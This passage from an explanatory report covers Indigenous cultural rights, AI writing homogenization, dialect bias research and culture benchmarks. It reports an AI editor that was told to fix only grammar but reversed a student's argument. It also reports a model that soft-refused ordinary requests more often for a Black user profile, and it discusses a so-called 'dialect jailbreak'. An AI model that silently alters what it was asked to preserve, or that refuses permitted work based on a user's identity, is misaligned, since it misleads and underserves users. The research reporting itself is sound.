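| Who can sue? | Nobody | The painter or a buyer of the copyright, but not the council |

Copyright does not protect the style of the banded landscapes either, because it covers only particular works. The painter might still object to the copy the collector made of the photograph. In the United States, the developer could answer that training is fair use, a defence whose limits the courts are still working out. European Union law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the copyright holder has reserved that right, which nobody can do for the spiral because nobody holds a copyright in it.

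An Australian judge came close to filling this gap in 1998, in *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles*. A company had sold cloth that copied a Ganalbingu artist's painting of a sacred waterhole, and the Ganalbingu people claimed a share in the copyright. The judge rejected collective ownership but held that the artist owed the people a duty to protect the painting, and that they might have had their own remedy if he had failed to sue. This reasoning applies only to a recent painting in which a living artist holds copyright, so it would not cover a spiral that an AI image generator drew without copying a particular painting.

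Some countries, including Panama and Kenya, have passed special laws for traditional cultural expressions, but a national law is hard to enforce against a developer abroad. Many Indigenous representatives therefore want international rules.

### What international law covers

The broadest rule is Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. It recognises a right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" cultural heritage, including traditional cultural expressions. In *Indigenous Peoples and AI*, Kasosi (2025) argues that states and developers violate this right when they generate sacred imagery without a people's consent.

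This is a weak legal claim against a company. A declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, and Article 31 calls on states, not companies, to take protective measures. A people can cite it to a court or a parliament but cannot rely on it alone to sue a company that scrapes its material. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025) traces the more general right to take part in cultural life to a binding treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, but the covenant also places its duties on states.

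In May 2024 the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted a treaty on patents involving genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. According to IISD, a research institute, a patent applicant whose invention is based on a genetic resource, such as a medicinal plant, must disclose the resource's country of origin or source. If the invention is based on knowledge associated with the resource, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided that knowledge.

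The treaty could therefore help a community whose healers knew what the plant does. It does not cover songs, stories, designs or ceremonies, and it does not apply to a company that trains a model on a people's plant lore but never seeks a patent. AI may also weaken the treaty where it does apply. At an event that WHO (2026) helped to organise, the law professor Margo Bagley said that AI could speed up drug discovery based on traditional medicine while making the contributions of knowledge holders harder to trace. A chemist who gets an idea from a chatbot may be unable to find out which community it came from, and the treaty allows patent applicants to declare that they do not know the source.

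The treaty is not yet in force. It will take effect three months after the fifteenth country ratifies or accedes to it. Overheid.nl's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists four countries that have done so: Malawi, Uganda, Albania and, since July 2026, Peru. Liberia may be next. Its Senate approved ratification in November, as allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports, but this will count only when the government deposits the document with WIPO. WIPO (2026) lists Australia as a signatory, but Australia has not ratified the treaty.

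Only four countries have joined in 26 months, and at that pace the fifteenth would join in about 2032. ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026), by the law professor Chidi Oguamanam, mentions unofficial signs that several more governments have started the process. It also describes the United States as a staunch opponent and finds little interest among industrialised countries.

### The talks on cultural expressions

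The same WIPO committee is negotiating separately over traditional cultural expressions. Its current mandate, given in WIPO's *Report on the Intergovernmental Committee on Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources* (2025), is to finalise an agreement on one or more legal instruments, which may or may not be binding. In July 2027 WIPO's General Assembly will decide whether to call a diplomatic conference, where states settle and adopt a treaty, continue negotiating, or do both.

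The negotiators made little progress in March 2026. Namboodiri (2026) reports in *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalled*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, that they discussed an instrument's beneficiaries, its aims, the scope of protection and what should qualify. They agreed on no changes to the text. WIPO's *IGC 52 Summary* (2026) confirms that the committee carried the drafts forward, and its *Brief Summary of Documents* (2026) lists the same drafts for the September session.

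One dispute is over the word "Peoples" in "Indigenous Peoples." Negotiators still have it in brackets, which mark wording they have not agreed on, although the 2024 treaty uses the full term. The word matters because a people can hold rights collectively and govern itself. According to a paper WIPO published for the March session, the wording could raise constitutional problems for some states, and in others the terms do not match how the country describes the groups it wants to protect.

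States also disagree about the kind of instrument they want. The European Union thinks any instrument should be non-binding (Council of the EU, 2025). African states want faster work on the text and complained that three days of information sessions in March had delayed it. Indigenous people and local communities have the most at stake but can seldom afford to attend. WIPO's fund for Indigenous participants paid for two representatives in March and had 2,315 Swiss francs uncommitted in August (WIPO, *Participation of Indigenous and Local Communities*, 2026).

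### National laws in the United States and Australia

The US Indian Arts and Crafts Act of 1990 is a labelling law that forbids selling goods in a way that falsely suggests that Native Americans, or a particular tribe, made them. If an online seller advertised AI-generated prints as the work of Navajo artists, the Navajo Nation could sue. Prosecutors could also bring charges, and an individual's first offence can carry up to five years in prison if the sales total at least $1,000.

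The same seller could probably avoid the Act by describing the prints as "Navajo-inspired, made with AI". The Act does not forbid outsiders to use a style, nor does it cover scraping or training. A developer would be at risk only for marketing the output as Native-made. The Act also covers only tribes recognised in the United States, so it does not protect Māori or Aboriginal artists. Even in America, it would have been little use against Bush Legend, because that channel offered videos and subscriptions, not craft goods.

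Australia's Department of Infrastructure, which is also responsible for the arts, plans a law that would recognise First Nations peoples' rights in their traditional knowledge and cultural expressions and give them enforceable remedies. An expert group of eight, chaired by Terri Janke, is helping to develop it. The government's *Expert working group on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property* describes the law as a key commitment in the national cultural policy. The consultation papers in the Office for the Arts' *Reference documents for stand-alone legislation* contain only a fact sheet and a questionnaire, with no bill, so nobody can yet enforce the proposed rights.

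The law's effect on AI will largely depend on how its drafters define "use". If it covers only the sale of copies, a people could take legal action against a shop that sold prints of its paintings, but not against a developer that trained a model on them. If it covers training, a court would still have to decide whether it applies to a foreign company that trained its model overseas.

### Principles, labels and licences

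Communities have made their own rules without waiting for these laws. The rules are based on Indigenous data sovereignty, the idea that a people should govern data about itself and its culture.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are the most general. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published them in 2019. They complement an earlier set called FAIR, which covers how to make data easy to find and reuse but not who should benefit. An archive that follows CARE might ask a people's council before releasing old recordings, then agree on how any income will return to the community. Kasosi wants technology companies to follow the principles too. The principles bind only those who accept them, for example through a grant or contract, so a company that scrapes data has no legal duty to comply.

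Traditional Knowledge labels are more specific. Local Contexts, which runs the system, provides icons for different types of rules, such as attribution, no commercial use, or secret and sacred material. A community picks a label and writes its text, and a museum then displays the label beside its record of the item. In the invented case, the gallery could have shown the council's secret-and-sacred label next to the photograph of the canvas.

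Visitors to the gallery's page would see the label, but a scraper might not keep it, because programs that gather pictures for training typically save the image with a short caption and discard the rest of the page. A label that survived would not be a licence or create a new legal right, but a developer who had received it could no longer claim to be unaware of the rule.

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that objected to Whisper, uses a licence named after kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, because it regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. It grants access to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to, and pass benefits back to Māori. These terms bind only organisations that agree to them. If a company scraped a public broadcast, Te Hiku would have to rely on copyright in the recording or on the website's terms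 of use, and it is uncertain how either applies to AI training. The licence therefore works best for data that Te Hiku has never put online.

Te Hiku has such data because people trusted it with recordings of their voices. In a 2018 campaign, about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days by reading phrases aloud. Te Hiku used the recordings to train its own speech recognition system. In 2024 Nvidia, whose software Te Hiku used, reported accuracy of 92 percent for Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English. If accuracy here means the share of words transcribed correctly, Te Hiku's system made roughly 8 errors per 100 Māori words, compared with 38.5 for the best version of Whisper in 2022. The two tests used different recordings, and both systems are now old, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result still shows that a community can build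 a useful system without giving its recordings to a large developer.

### Projects that communities direct

Other communities start from a commercial model and try to control how people use it. The Dambimangari community in the Kimberley, in north-western Australia, includes the Wororra people, whose language is oral. Francis Woolagoodja's grandfather, a Wororra lawman, worked for decades with anthropologists, linguists and filmmakers. One of them filmed him repainting rock art of the Wandjina, the creation spirit in the fake picture on Facebook. The notes and recordings ended up in institutions thousands of kilometres away.

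Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026), in *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, describe using Anthropic's Claude to read difficult handwriting in notebooks, compare family trees across sources and organise hundreds of scans. This took hours instead of the usual months. They then told Claude to answer only from material they had chosen, such as published research, verified archives and records the community had approved. This let them ask about Wororra culture in plain language. Mistakes in family trees could have serious consequences, because the trees help determine who can speak for an area of land.

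Vaughan and Woolagoodja report no error rate, and they warn that such tools can mix up sources and present guesses as facts. A general chatbot also does not account for restrictions on knowledge that only women, only elders or only people with ceremonial authority may receive. They are therefore developing a closed system that the community would govern, with sources it has collectively endorsed. The system is still a concept, so its ability to enforce such restrictions is untested. Restricted material should stay out of training data altogether, because software can check who has logged in before it fetches a document but cannot reliably stop a model from reproducing material it was trained on.

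The Latin American project *AIAI* (Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity) started in 2023 by letting Indigenous artists, writers, teachers and community leaders try Midjourney. The organisers expected the tool to be biased but wanted to learn what the artists would think of it. In early 2024 the group designed its own image generator, based on Stable Diffusion. The group has shown early results in Leeds, Santiago and Dublin.

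The project's book, *Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity* (Pitman, De Berduccy and Rauh, 2026), records the responses of a small group of artists. They valued the generators for "dreaming", or imagining Indigenous futures, but were frustrated when the generators distorted Indigenous cultures. Their responses do not measure the generators' accuracy. The project's own generator also raises a problem of consent, because it is built on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on pictures that others had scraped from the web.

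*Beyond Bias*, an initiative of the company Gooey.AI and Goethe-Institut India, let participants make their own training sets. Prasad, Singh and Simmons (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, report on nine workshops with more than 200 people. When participants asked standard generators for a Mughal miniature, a detailed style of Indian court painting, they often got a symmetrical palace with ornate clothes and little of the storytelling. They then collected pictures and used them to adjust an image model called Flux through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition:

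new weights = *W* + *BA*

*W* is a large table of original weights, and *B* and *A* are much smaller tables whose product has the same size as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 percent as many as *W*. A small group can therefore train *B* and *A* for little money. It can also keep them in a separate file and decide who gets a copy.

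With these additions, participants made miniatures of women protesting in New Delhi and riding bicycles, and versions of the Lascaux cave paintings that better matched the originals' textures and animal forms. Prasad and colleagues, one of whom works for Gooey.AI, base these comparisons on workshop discussions and examples, not on blind ratings. In a workshop at the Royal College of Art, participants could choose whether to share their datasets publicly and let developers use them for future models. That choice is better than none, but sharing a dataset publicly is as hard to undo as the release of Whisper. Participants also complained that they still depended on commercial models whose training data outsiders could not inspect.

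### Who can consent for a group

All these tools require somebody who can give permission, but a people's elected council, traditional elders and artists may disagree, and two peoples may share a design. Many Māori speakers trust Te Hiku, but it does not speak for every Māori person, and a speaker is free to give recordings to someone else.

Leaving the decision to governments would be simpler, but a government can misrepresent a people's culture. Kasosi, who is Maasai, describes a 2024 campaign in which Kenya's State Department of Culture used AI-generated pictures of Maasai people. Men in the pictures wore a neck ornament that Kasosi says is traditionally for women. A treaty that let a state consent on behalf of its peoples could have put that department in charge of giving permission to use Maasai cultural material.

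A valid refusal is easier to identify than a valid permission. In the invented case, the council has refused use of the spiral and no member disagrees, so a developer can comply without deciding who represents the people on other matters. Permission to train on all of the people's art would need much wider agreement, and there may be no single body that can give it. A developer who cannot find the right person to ask still does not have permission.

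Consent can also change. A *UN Chronicle* article (United Nations, 2026) argues that consent should cover the whole life of an AI system, including later revisions. If a community withdraws consent, the developer can delete a document that a chatbot looks up, or a LoRA file. Removing a painting's influence from a finished model is much harder and may mean training the model again. Before training, a developer should therefore tell the community which kinds of permission it will be able to withdraw.

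### Whether refusing makes misrepresentation worse

The strongest practical objection to withholding data is that models will still learn about a community from outsiders. Suppose 1,000 pictures of a community's art are online, 300 from members and 700 from tourists and souvenir shops. If the members withdraw all of theirs, an image generator will learn the art only from outsiders' pictures. A similar imbalance already affects African American Language, much of which reaches models through song lyrics and company accounts.

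But the members do not have to withdraw everything. If only 20 of their pictures show the spiral and they withdraw those, 280 of the remaining 980 pictures are still theirs, or 29 percent instead of 30. This would protect the spiral with almost no loss of accuracy on everything else, although some of the tourists' photographs may show it too. The *UN Chronicle* article similarly distinguishes between knowledge to protect, knowledge to share only under a community's rules, and knowledge that nobody should digitise.

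The objection is weak for secret material, since a people that wants no pictures of a ceremony gains nothing from accurate ones. It is stronger for everyday language, because a Māori speaker who uses a general assistant at work benefits if it understands Māori, and Te Hiku's own system does not help inside someone else's product. Licensing could meet that need on terms the community accepts, if developers agreed to them.

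Nobody in these projects has compared a model trained with a community's withheld material against one trained without it, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. The trade-off also differs between communities. Te Hiku had a broadcasting archive, engineers and thousands of willing speakers. A community with a few hundred speakers and no technical staff may have to choose between a poor general model and no tool. Outsiders should not assume this community will choose as Te Hiku did.

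## Effects on people who write and speak differently

A default culture can also affect the people who use a model. A writing assistant may change how they express themselves, and a system that grades or ranks text may rate them lower because of their dialect. The evidence on writing assistants comes from experiments with volunteers, while most of the evidence on dialect comes from tests of models.

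### Autocomplete in India and the United States

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short pieces in English: three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with autocomplete from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever these writers paused, it suggested up to ten words, which they could accept with the Tab key or ignore.

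The suggestions saved both groups time.

| Average time per piece | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 35 percent |
| Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 30 percent |

The two groups' savings did not differ significantly. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that the Americans benefited more, because the Indians accepted more suggestions (25 percent, compared with 19 percent) for a similar gain. They divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, and the Indians scored lower. But this measure lowers the score of anyone who accepts many suggestions, even if accepting them takes no effort, so it is weak evidence that the tool served Indians worse.

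The evidence on style is stronger. The researchers converted each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared Indian and American pieces on the same topic. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. To see which group had changed, the researchers compared writers with suggestions in each country to writers without them in the other. Suggestions brought the Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' natural style, and the Americans' writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to the Indians'.

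A simple classifier correctly predicted the writer's country from the embedding 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. For the leave requests alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. About 55 percent of the writers with suggestions were Indian, so always predicting "Indian" would have been right about that often. The leave requests were not about food or festivals, so the drop suggests that the style itself had converged.

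Two descriptions of Diwali illustrate the change. An Indian who wrote without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who wrote with suggestions, described family gatherings, "joyous celebrations", new clothes and gifts. The second description still mentioned lamps and fireworks, and some of the difference may come from the writers rather than the suggestions.

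Suggestions had less effect on what people chose to write about. The tool always suggested Christmas as the first festival, yet the share of Indians who wrote about it hardly changed (3 of 24 without suggestions and 5 of 36 with them). Sushi was often the first food suggested, and three Indians with suggestions named it as their favourite, compared with none without.

The similarity result is probably less certain than the experiment's significance test suggests, because the test treats every pair of texts as independent, although each Indian text written without suggestions appears in 29 pairs. The classifier's results support the same conclusion, however. GPT-4o is now an old model, and nobody tested whether the participants' style stayed changed after they stopped using the tool.

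### AI-drafted email in Japan and the United States

Many email programs now offer a complete draft, which leaves the writer less to decide. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested such drafts on 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Each participant wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one asking a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. They wrote the first email without AI. For the other two, they could request an AI draft, in a low-context style for one email and a high-context style for the other.

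People state their point directly in low-context communication and leave more for the reader to infer in high-context communication. This study also treated softening a request with apologies and polite forms as high-context. The researchers counted such markers per 100 words and found significantly more in the Japanese emails than in the American ones when neither group used AI. The table shows how far the drafts moved each group from its own style.

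| Change in markers per 100 words | Low-context draft | High-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese employees | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American employees | −0.53 | +4.90 |

One American who wrote without AI told the boss that "we need to stick to our basics and revert changes". Another, who started from the high-context draft, apologised for the inconvenience during a busy schedule and asked whether it would be possible to reconsider.

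People kept most of the draft, which supplied an average of 87 to 95 percent of the words in their finished emails. The Japanese employees kept slightly less of the low-context draft than of the high-context one (87 percent against 90), but their changes were far too small to restore their usual style. The Americans kept about the same amount of both.

Sakai and colleagues interpret the table as showing that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. Simple arithmetic may explain most of the pattern. If a person's own words keep their usual style, then approximately:

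shift = share of the email taken from the draft × (draft's score − writer's usual score)

If a Japanese employee usually uses 7 markers per 100 words and takes 87 percent of an email from a draft that uses 3, the email's rate falls by 0.87 × (7 − 3), or about 3.5. If 90 percent comes from a draft that uses 8, the rate rises by only 0.9. The first draft changes the email more, even though the employee keeps less of it, because its style is further from the employee's own. People whose style differs most from the draft's therefore lose the most of their own style.

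Everyday tools may cause smaller shifts than these, because the researchers had three models write candidate drafts and chose the pairs that contrasted most. The models averaged 10.5 markers per 100 words when prompted in Japanese and 7.8 when prompted in English. A Japanese employee who asked for a draft in Japanese would therefore probably get something closer to their usual style than the low-context draft in the experiment.

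The results also leave out people who did not request both drafts. About 97 percent of the Japanese employees requested both, compared with only 64 percent of the Americans, and some who did not said they preferred to express themselves in their own words. Nobody sent the emails, so the experiment cannot show whether a Japanese supervisor would find a direct email rude, as an Iranian might find it rude when someone takes taarof literally.

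### Whether similarity scores measure similarity

Homogenization means that people's writing becomes more alike. Researchers often measure it with the average cosine similarity between embeddings, but *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that some versions of this score depend mainly on the length of the texts.

The problem is worst when a program makes a text's embedding by averaging the lists of numbers for its individual words. In a simplified model, each word's list has a part that all words share and a random part of its own. The expected similarity of two unrelated texts of *n* words is then roughly:

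similarity = *c*² ÷ (*c*² + *s*² ÷ *n*)

Here *c* is the size of the shared part and *s* is the typical size of the random part. Averaging cancels the random parts, so the shared part dominates in longer texts. If *c* and *s* are both 1, two 10-word texts have a similarity of 0.91 and two 100-word texts 0.99, although the longer texts have no more in common. The effect also appears in real text. Under one such method, the average similarity of 20,000 Reddit comments was 0.904 when Liu and Shu cut them to 10 words and 0.968 when they cut them to 150.

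This artifact had already produced a false finding. In August 2026 the first author reported that conservatives on a political forum began to write more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while progressives on a similar forum did not. But the conservatives' average comment had shrunk from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Their similarity score also fell and then levelled off, which looked like an effect of AI. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81 percent of the apparent difference between the two groups remained.

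Liu withdrew the claim three months later. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed all 6.06 million comments with a program trained to compare meaning, and compared only comments of similar length. The difference between the groups fell to 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Conservative and progressive comments had grown more alike, but this happened between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT.

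Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies to find out which other findings might be affected, and rated ten as having at least a medium risk. Most of the ten compare different periods, during which text lengths can drift, or use embeddings not designed for comparing meaning. They gave lower ratings to all 14 studies that compared groups at a single time using more suitable embeddings. The autocomplete experiment has this design, and its four groups wrote pieces of similar length. Liu and Shu also reanalysed a well-known experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which ideas from AI made people's short stories more alike, and the effect remained with all three kinds of embedding they tried.

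The dispute therefore weakens claims that whole websites have converged since ChatGPT much more than it weakens the randomised experiments. It does not affect the email study's main result, which comes from counting markers per 100 words.

### Similar wording and similar ideas

Even a valid similarity score may not show that people's ideas have converged. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to solve the same problem. Many of the programs set a random seed, a number that makes their random choices repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, after a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 91.9 percent of the programs that set a seed used 42, and that share had grown faster after ChatGPT's release.

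The programs also became more alike in their literal wording, such as variable names. But embeddings designed to capture a program's purpose and approach showed no significant change in trend. Burtch suggests that people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model, which fills in common defaults. In this view, earlier reports that AI homogenizes thought often treat similar wording as evidence of similar ideas.

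The explanation fits the autocomplete experiment quite well, since the Indian writers mostly chose their own festivals and let the tool supply some of the description. But it is less reassuring there than in programming, where two programs can use the same variable names and still solve a problem differently. A description of Diwali consists largely of its details, so leaving out the goddess changes what readers learn. Leaving the apology out of a Japanese email likewise changes the message.

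The programming evidence is not entirely clear either. Contests with more AI-written code comments also had slightly more similar approaches on one of two measures. Liu and Shu also could not confirm that any of the studies of change over time that they list, including a 2026 study by Burtch, had adjusted its similarity score for length.

AI editing can change a writer's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar, but it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The models also received a human reviewer's comments on each essay, which may have encouraged larger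 changes.

In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a chatbot produced nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side, and more of them felt that their essay was not in their own voice. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people without a firm opinion may have used it more. All were native English speakers, so the trial cannot show whether the effect is larger for people from other cultures.

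### Dialect bias in language models

People who keep their own way of writing may face dialect bias, a tendency to judge people differently because of the dialect they use, when a model evaluates their text. Training filters discard a disproportionate share of African American Language, and the text that remains still contains associations with the dialect.

The best-known study of these associations is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024). They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The models received a text in African American Language, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or a version in Standard American English. They then had to predict what the writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race.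 For each adjective, the researchers compared the two probabilities:

association = average of log(P(adjective after the dialect text) ÷ P(adjective after the standard text))

If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after the dialect text and 0.01 after the standard text, the score for that pair would be log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero would mean the dialect made no difference.

The study covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For three of the older model families, the five adjectives most strongly associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These adjectives were also among the top five that Americans chose for Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the strongest associations were all positive, but the strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. The preference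 tuning that both models went through seems to have improved their answers about the named group without removing the associations with its dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues also had the models match writers to jobs and decide invented murder cases. The models matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and chose the death penalty for them more often. Tests with Appalachian English and text containing random errors showed that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not fully explain the results. Developers have since replaced these models, so the study is better evidence of how the bias works than of how strong it is today.

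### Dialect compared with stated identity

Haq and Saldías tested whether models respond differently to a person who states an identity than to one who only writes in a dialect. They gave two small downloadable models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, more than 24,000 requests to complete a sentence about politics, religion, race or gender. Some requests began with a profile, such as that of a Black male sales executive. Others had no profile, but the instruction was in African American Language, Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore) or standard English.

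Qwen never refused. For Gemma, changing "White" to "Black" in the profile raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. Nearly all of these were soft refusals, in which the model asked for the full prompt or otherwise avoided completing the sentence. The table gives the number of soft refusals for about 2,200 requests of each kind.

| Request | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
| Black profile, standard English | 630 |
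| No profile, African American Language | 116 |
| No profile, standard English | 95 |
| No profile, Singlish | 16 |

Haq and Saldías call the drop from 630 to 116 a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect bypasses the model's safety training. The third row makes this doubtful for African American Language, because plain requests with no profile produced even fewer refusals. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the profile. The White and Singaporean profiles together account for the remaining 848 soft refusals, so stating any profile appears to have made Gemma less likely to complete the sentence. The Black profile had the largest effect. Singlish did produce fewer refusals than standard English.

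The comparison between the Black and White profiles is the most convincing result because they differed by only one word. The dialect results are weaker evidence about real speakers. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with the help of a language model, and one begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which native speakers might find a caricature. The sentence after the instruction was always in standard English. *The Dialect Tax* (2026), which found dialect bias throughout the process of building a model, recommends collecting matched texts from native speakers instead of generating them by rule.

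### Judging two texts side by side

An employer who uses a model to rank applicants may have it compare them directly. For *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American Language, each paired with a version that crowd workers had rewritten in standard English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated each tweet separately in one condition, and both versions together in another. The effect size for each trait was:

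*d* = average difference between the two ratings ÷ standard deviation of the differences

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When rating each version separately, all three models favoured the standard one, mostly with small to medium effects. For "articulate", *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69. Side-by-side comparison increased the effects for most traits, and by an average of 52 percent for DeepSeek V3.

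Because *d* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation, it can rise even when the average difference in ratings stays the same. If the standard version scores 0.4 higher on average and the standard deviation is 0.8, *d* is 0.5. If comparing the tweets directly makes the differences more uniform and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, *d* rises to 0.8. But the average size of the gap between paired ratings also grew, so the ratings did move further apart. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase when the prompt did not name the dialect.

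Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often increased their bias, as it did for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o-mini in side-by-side comparisons. This is compatible with the 2024 finding that models were more positive when a prompt mentioned race, although Kondapally and colleagues present the two results as contradictory. The earlier prompts named a group of people rather than a dialect, and a model may have learned to avoid insulting Black people while still treating their dialect as bad English.

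The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard one. The training reduced the bias for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but in side-by-side comparisons it reduced the bias for four traits and increased it for eight.

Some of the measured bias may reflect formality. A crowd worker who rewrites a casual tweet in standard English may also make it more formal, and a formal sentence could reasonably score higher for sophistication. Formality would explain lower ratings for intelligence only if the model associates the two.

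### From associations to decisions

None of these dialect studies observed real decisions about people. The jobs and verdicts in the 2024 study were hypothetical, and Kondapally and colleagues measured ratings of tweets. Gemma's refusals come closest to a direct effect on a user, because a person with that profile would not have received the sentence they asked for. However, completing fragments from Wikipedia is not a common request.

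Dialect bias can keep an applicant from getting a job only if their text contains the dialect, the bias lowers their rank, and the employer acts on the ranking. Many speakers of African American Language switch to standard English in cover letters, which would reduce the risk there. They are less likely to switch in social media posts, which some hiring tools also analyse.

Hofmann and colleagues cite studies of people's decisions in which callers who sounded Black or Chicano were less likely to get an appointment to view a home in mainly white areas. Researchers could test AI screening in a similar way by submitting matched job applications in two dialects to employers that use it and recording which applicants the employers invite to an interview.

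## Tests with fixed answers

A hiring experiment of that kind would be slow and expensive. Most tests of cultural competence are much simpler. These tests, called benchmarks, are sets of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. To build a benchmark, researchers choose the cultures, write questions, collect answers from residents, settle disagreements among the residents and decide how to score a model's replies.

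### Building BLEnD

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested models in 13 languages on their knowledge of everyday life in 16 countries and regions. The languages have very different amounts of digital text, from English to Sundanese. The test also covers places that share a language but differ greatly in daily life, such as North and South Korea.

At least two people from each place proposed 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects, including food, family and work. They had to avoid yes-or-no questions and stereotyped topics, such as which parent looks after the children. The researchers then dropped duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country. Native speakers translated the remaining 500 questions, which would work with any country's name, into the local languages.

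Five people from each place answered each question in their own language, giving up to three short answers. They had all lived there for more than half their lives, except for some of the North Koreans. One or two reviewers from the same place discarded answers from people who misunderstood the question. They also merged different wordings of the same answer, such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and the researchers counted how many people gave each answer.

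### One question from votes to score

Myung and colleagues use people's answers to questions in two kinds of test. One question is which food is common in school cafeterias. Of the five South Koreans who answered it, four named kimchi and three named rice.

In the short-answer test, the model writes its own answer, and a program compares it with the residents' answers:

*s* = 1 if the reply contains any answer that a resident gave, otherwise 0

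score = 100 × (sum of *s* over all questions) ÷ number of questions

"Kimchi" and "rice" both score 1, although more residents named kimchi. "Pizza" scores 0 if no resident named it. The model gets each question twice, once directly and once with an instruction to play someone from the country, and the final score is the average. If it wrote "kimchi" once and "pizza" once, this question would add 0.1 points to its score for South Korea, out of a possible 0.2.

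In the multiple-choice test, which is in English, kimchi is the correct answer because it got the most votes. The wrong options are mostly answers that people in other countries gave to the same question. GPT-4 first removes any that overlap with what the South Koreans said, so rice cannot appear as a wrong option. A hypothetical question might offer kimchi, pizza, couscous and tacos.

In a 2024 test, 16 models averaged 79 percent on short questions about the United States in English and 12 percent on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4, the best of them, scored 32 points lower on questions about North Korea than on those about South Korea, although both sets were in Korean. These models are now old, but the test is still in use.

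### SemEval-2026 Task 7

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of language and place for one of that year's competitions. The additions include Moroccan Arabic, Basque, Irish, Tagalog and Sri Lankan Tamil. Teams could enter a short-answer track, a multiple-choice track or both, but could not train their systems on the questions.

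On the new questions, the top-ranked team averaged 94.8 percent in multiple choice but only 59.5 percent in short answers. The best short-answer system scored highest on English questions about Singapore, with 82.2 percent. The table shows its other scores.

| Place and local language | Score in the local language | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 72.6 | 64.0 |
| Japan, Japanese | 68.2 | 56.2 |
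| Basque Country, Basque | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| Ireland, Irish | 48.8 | 59.4 |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 36.0 | 52.2 |
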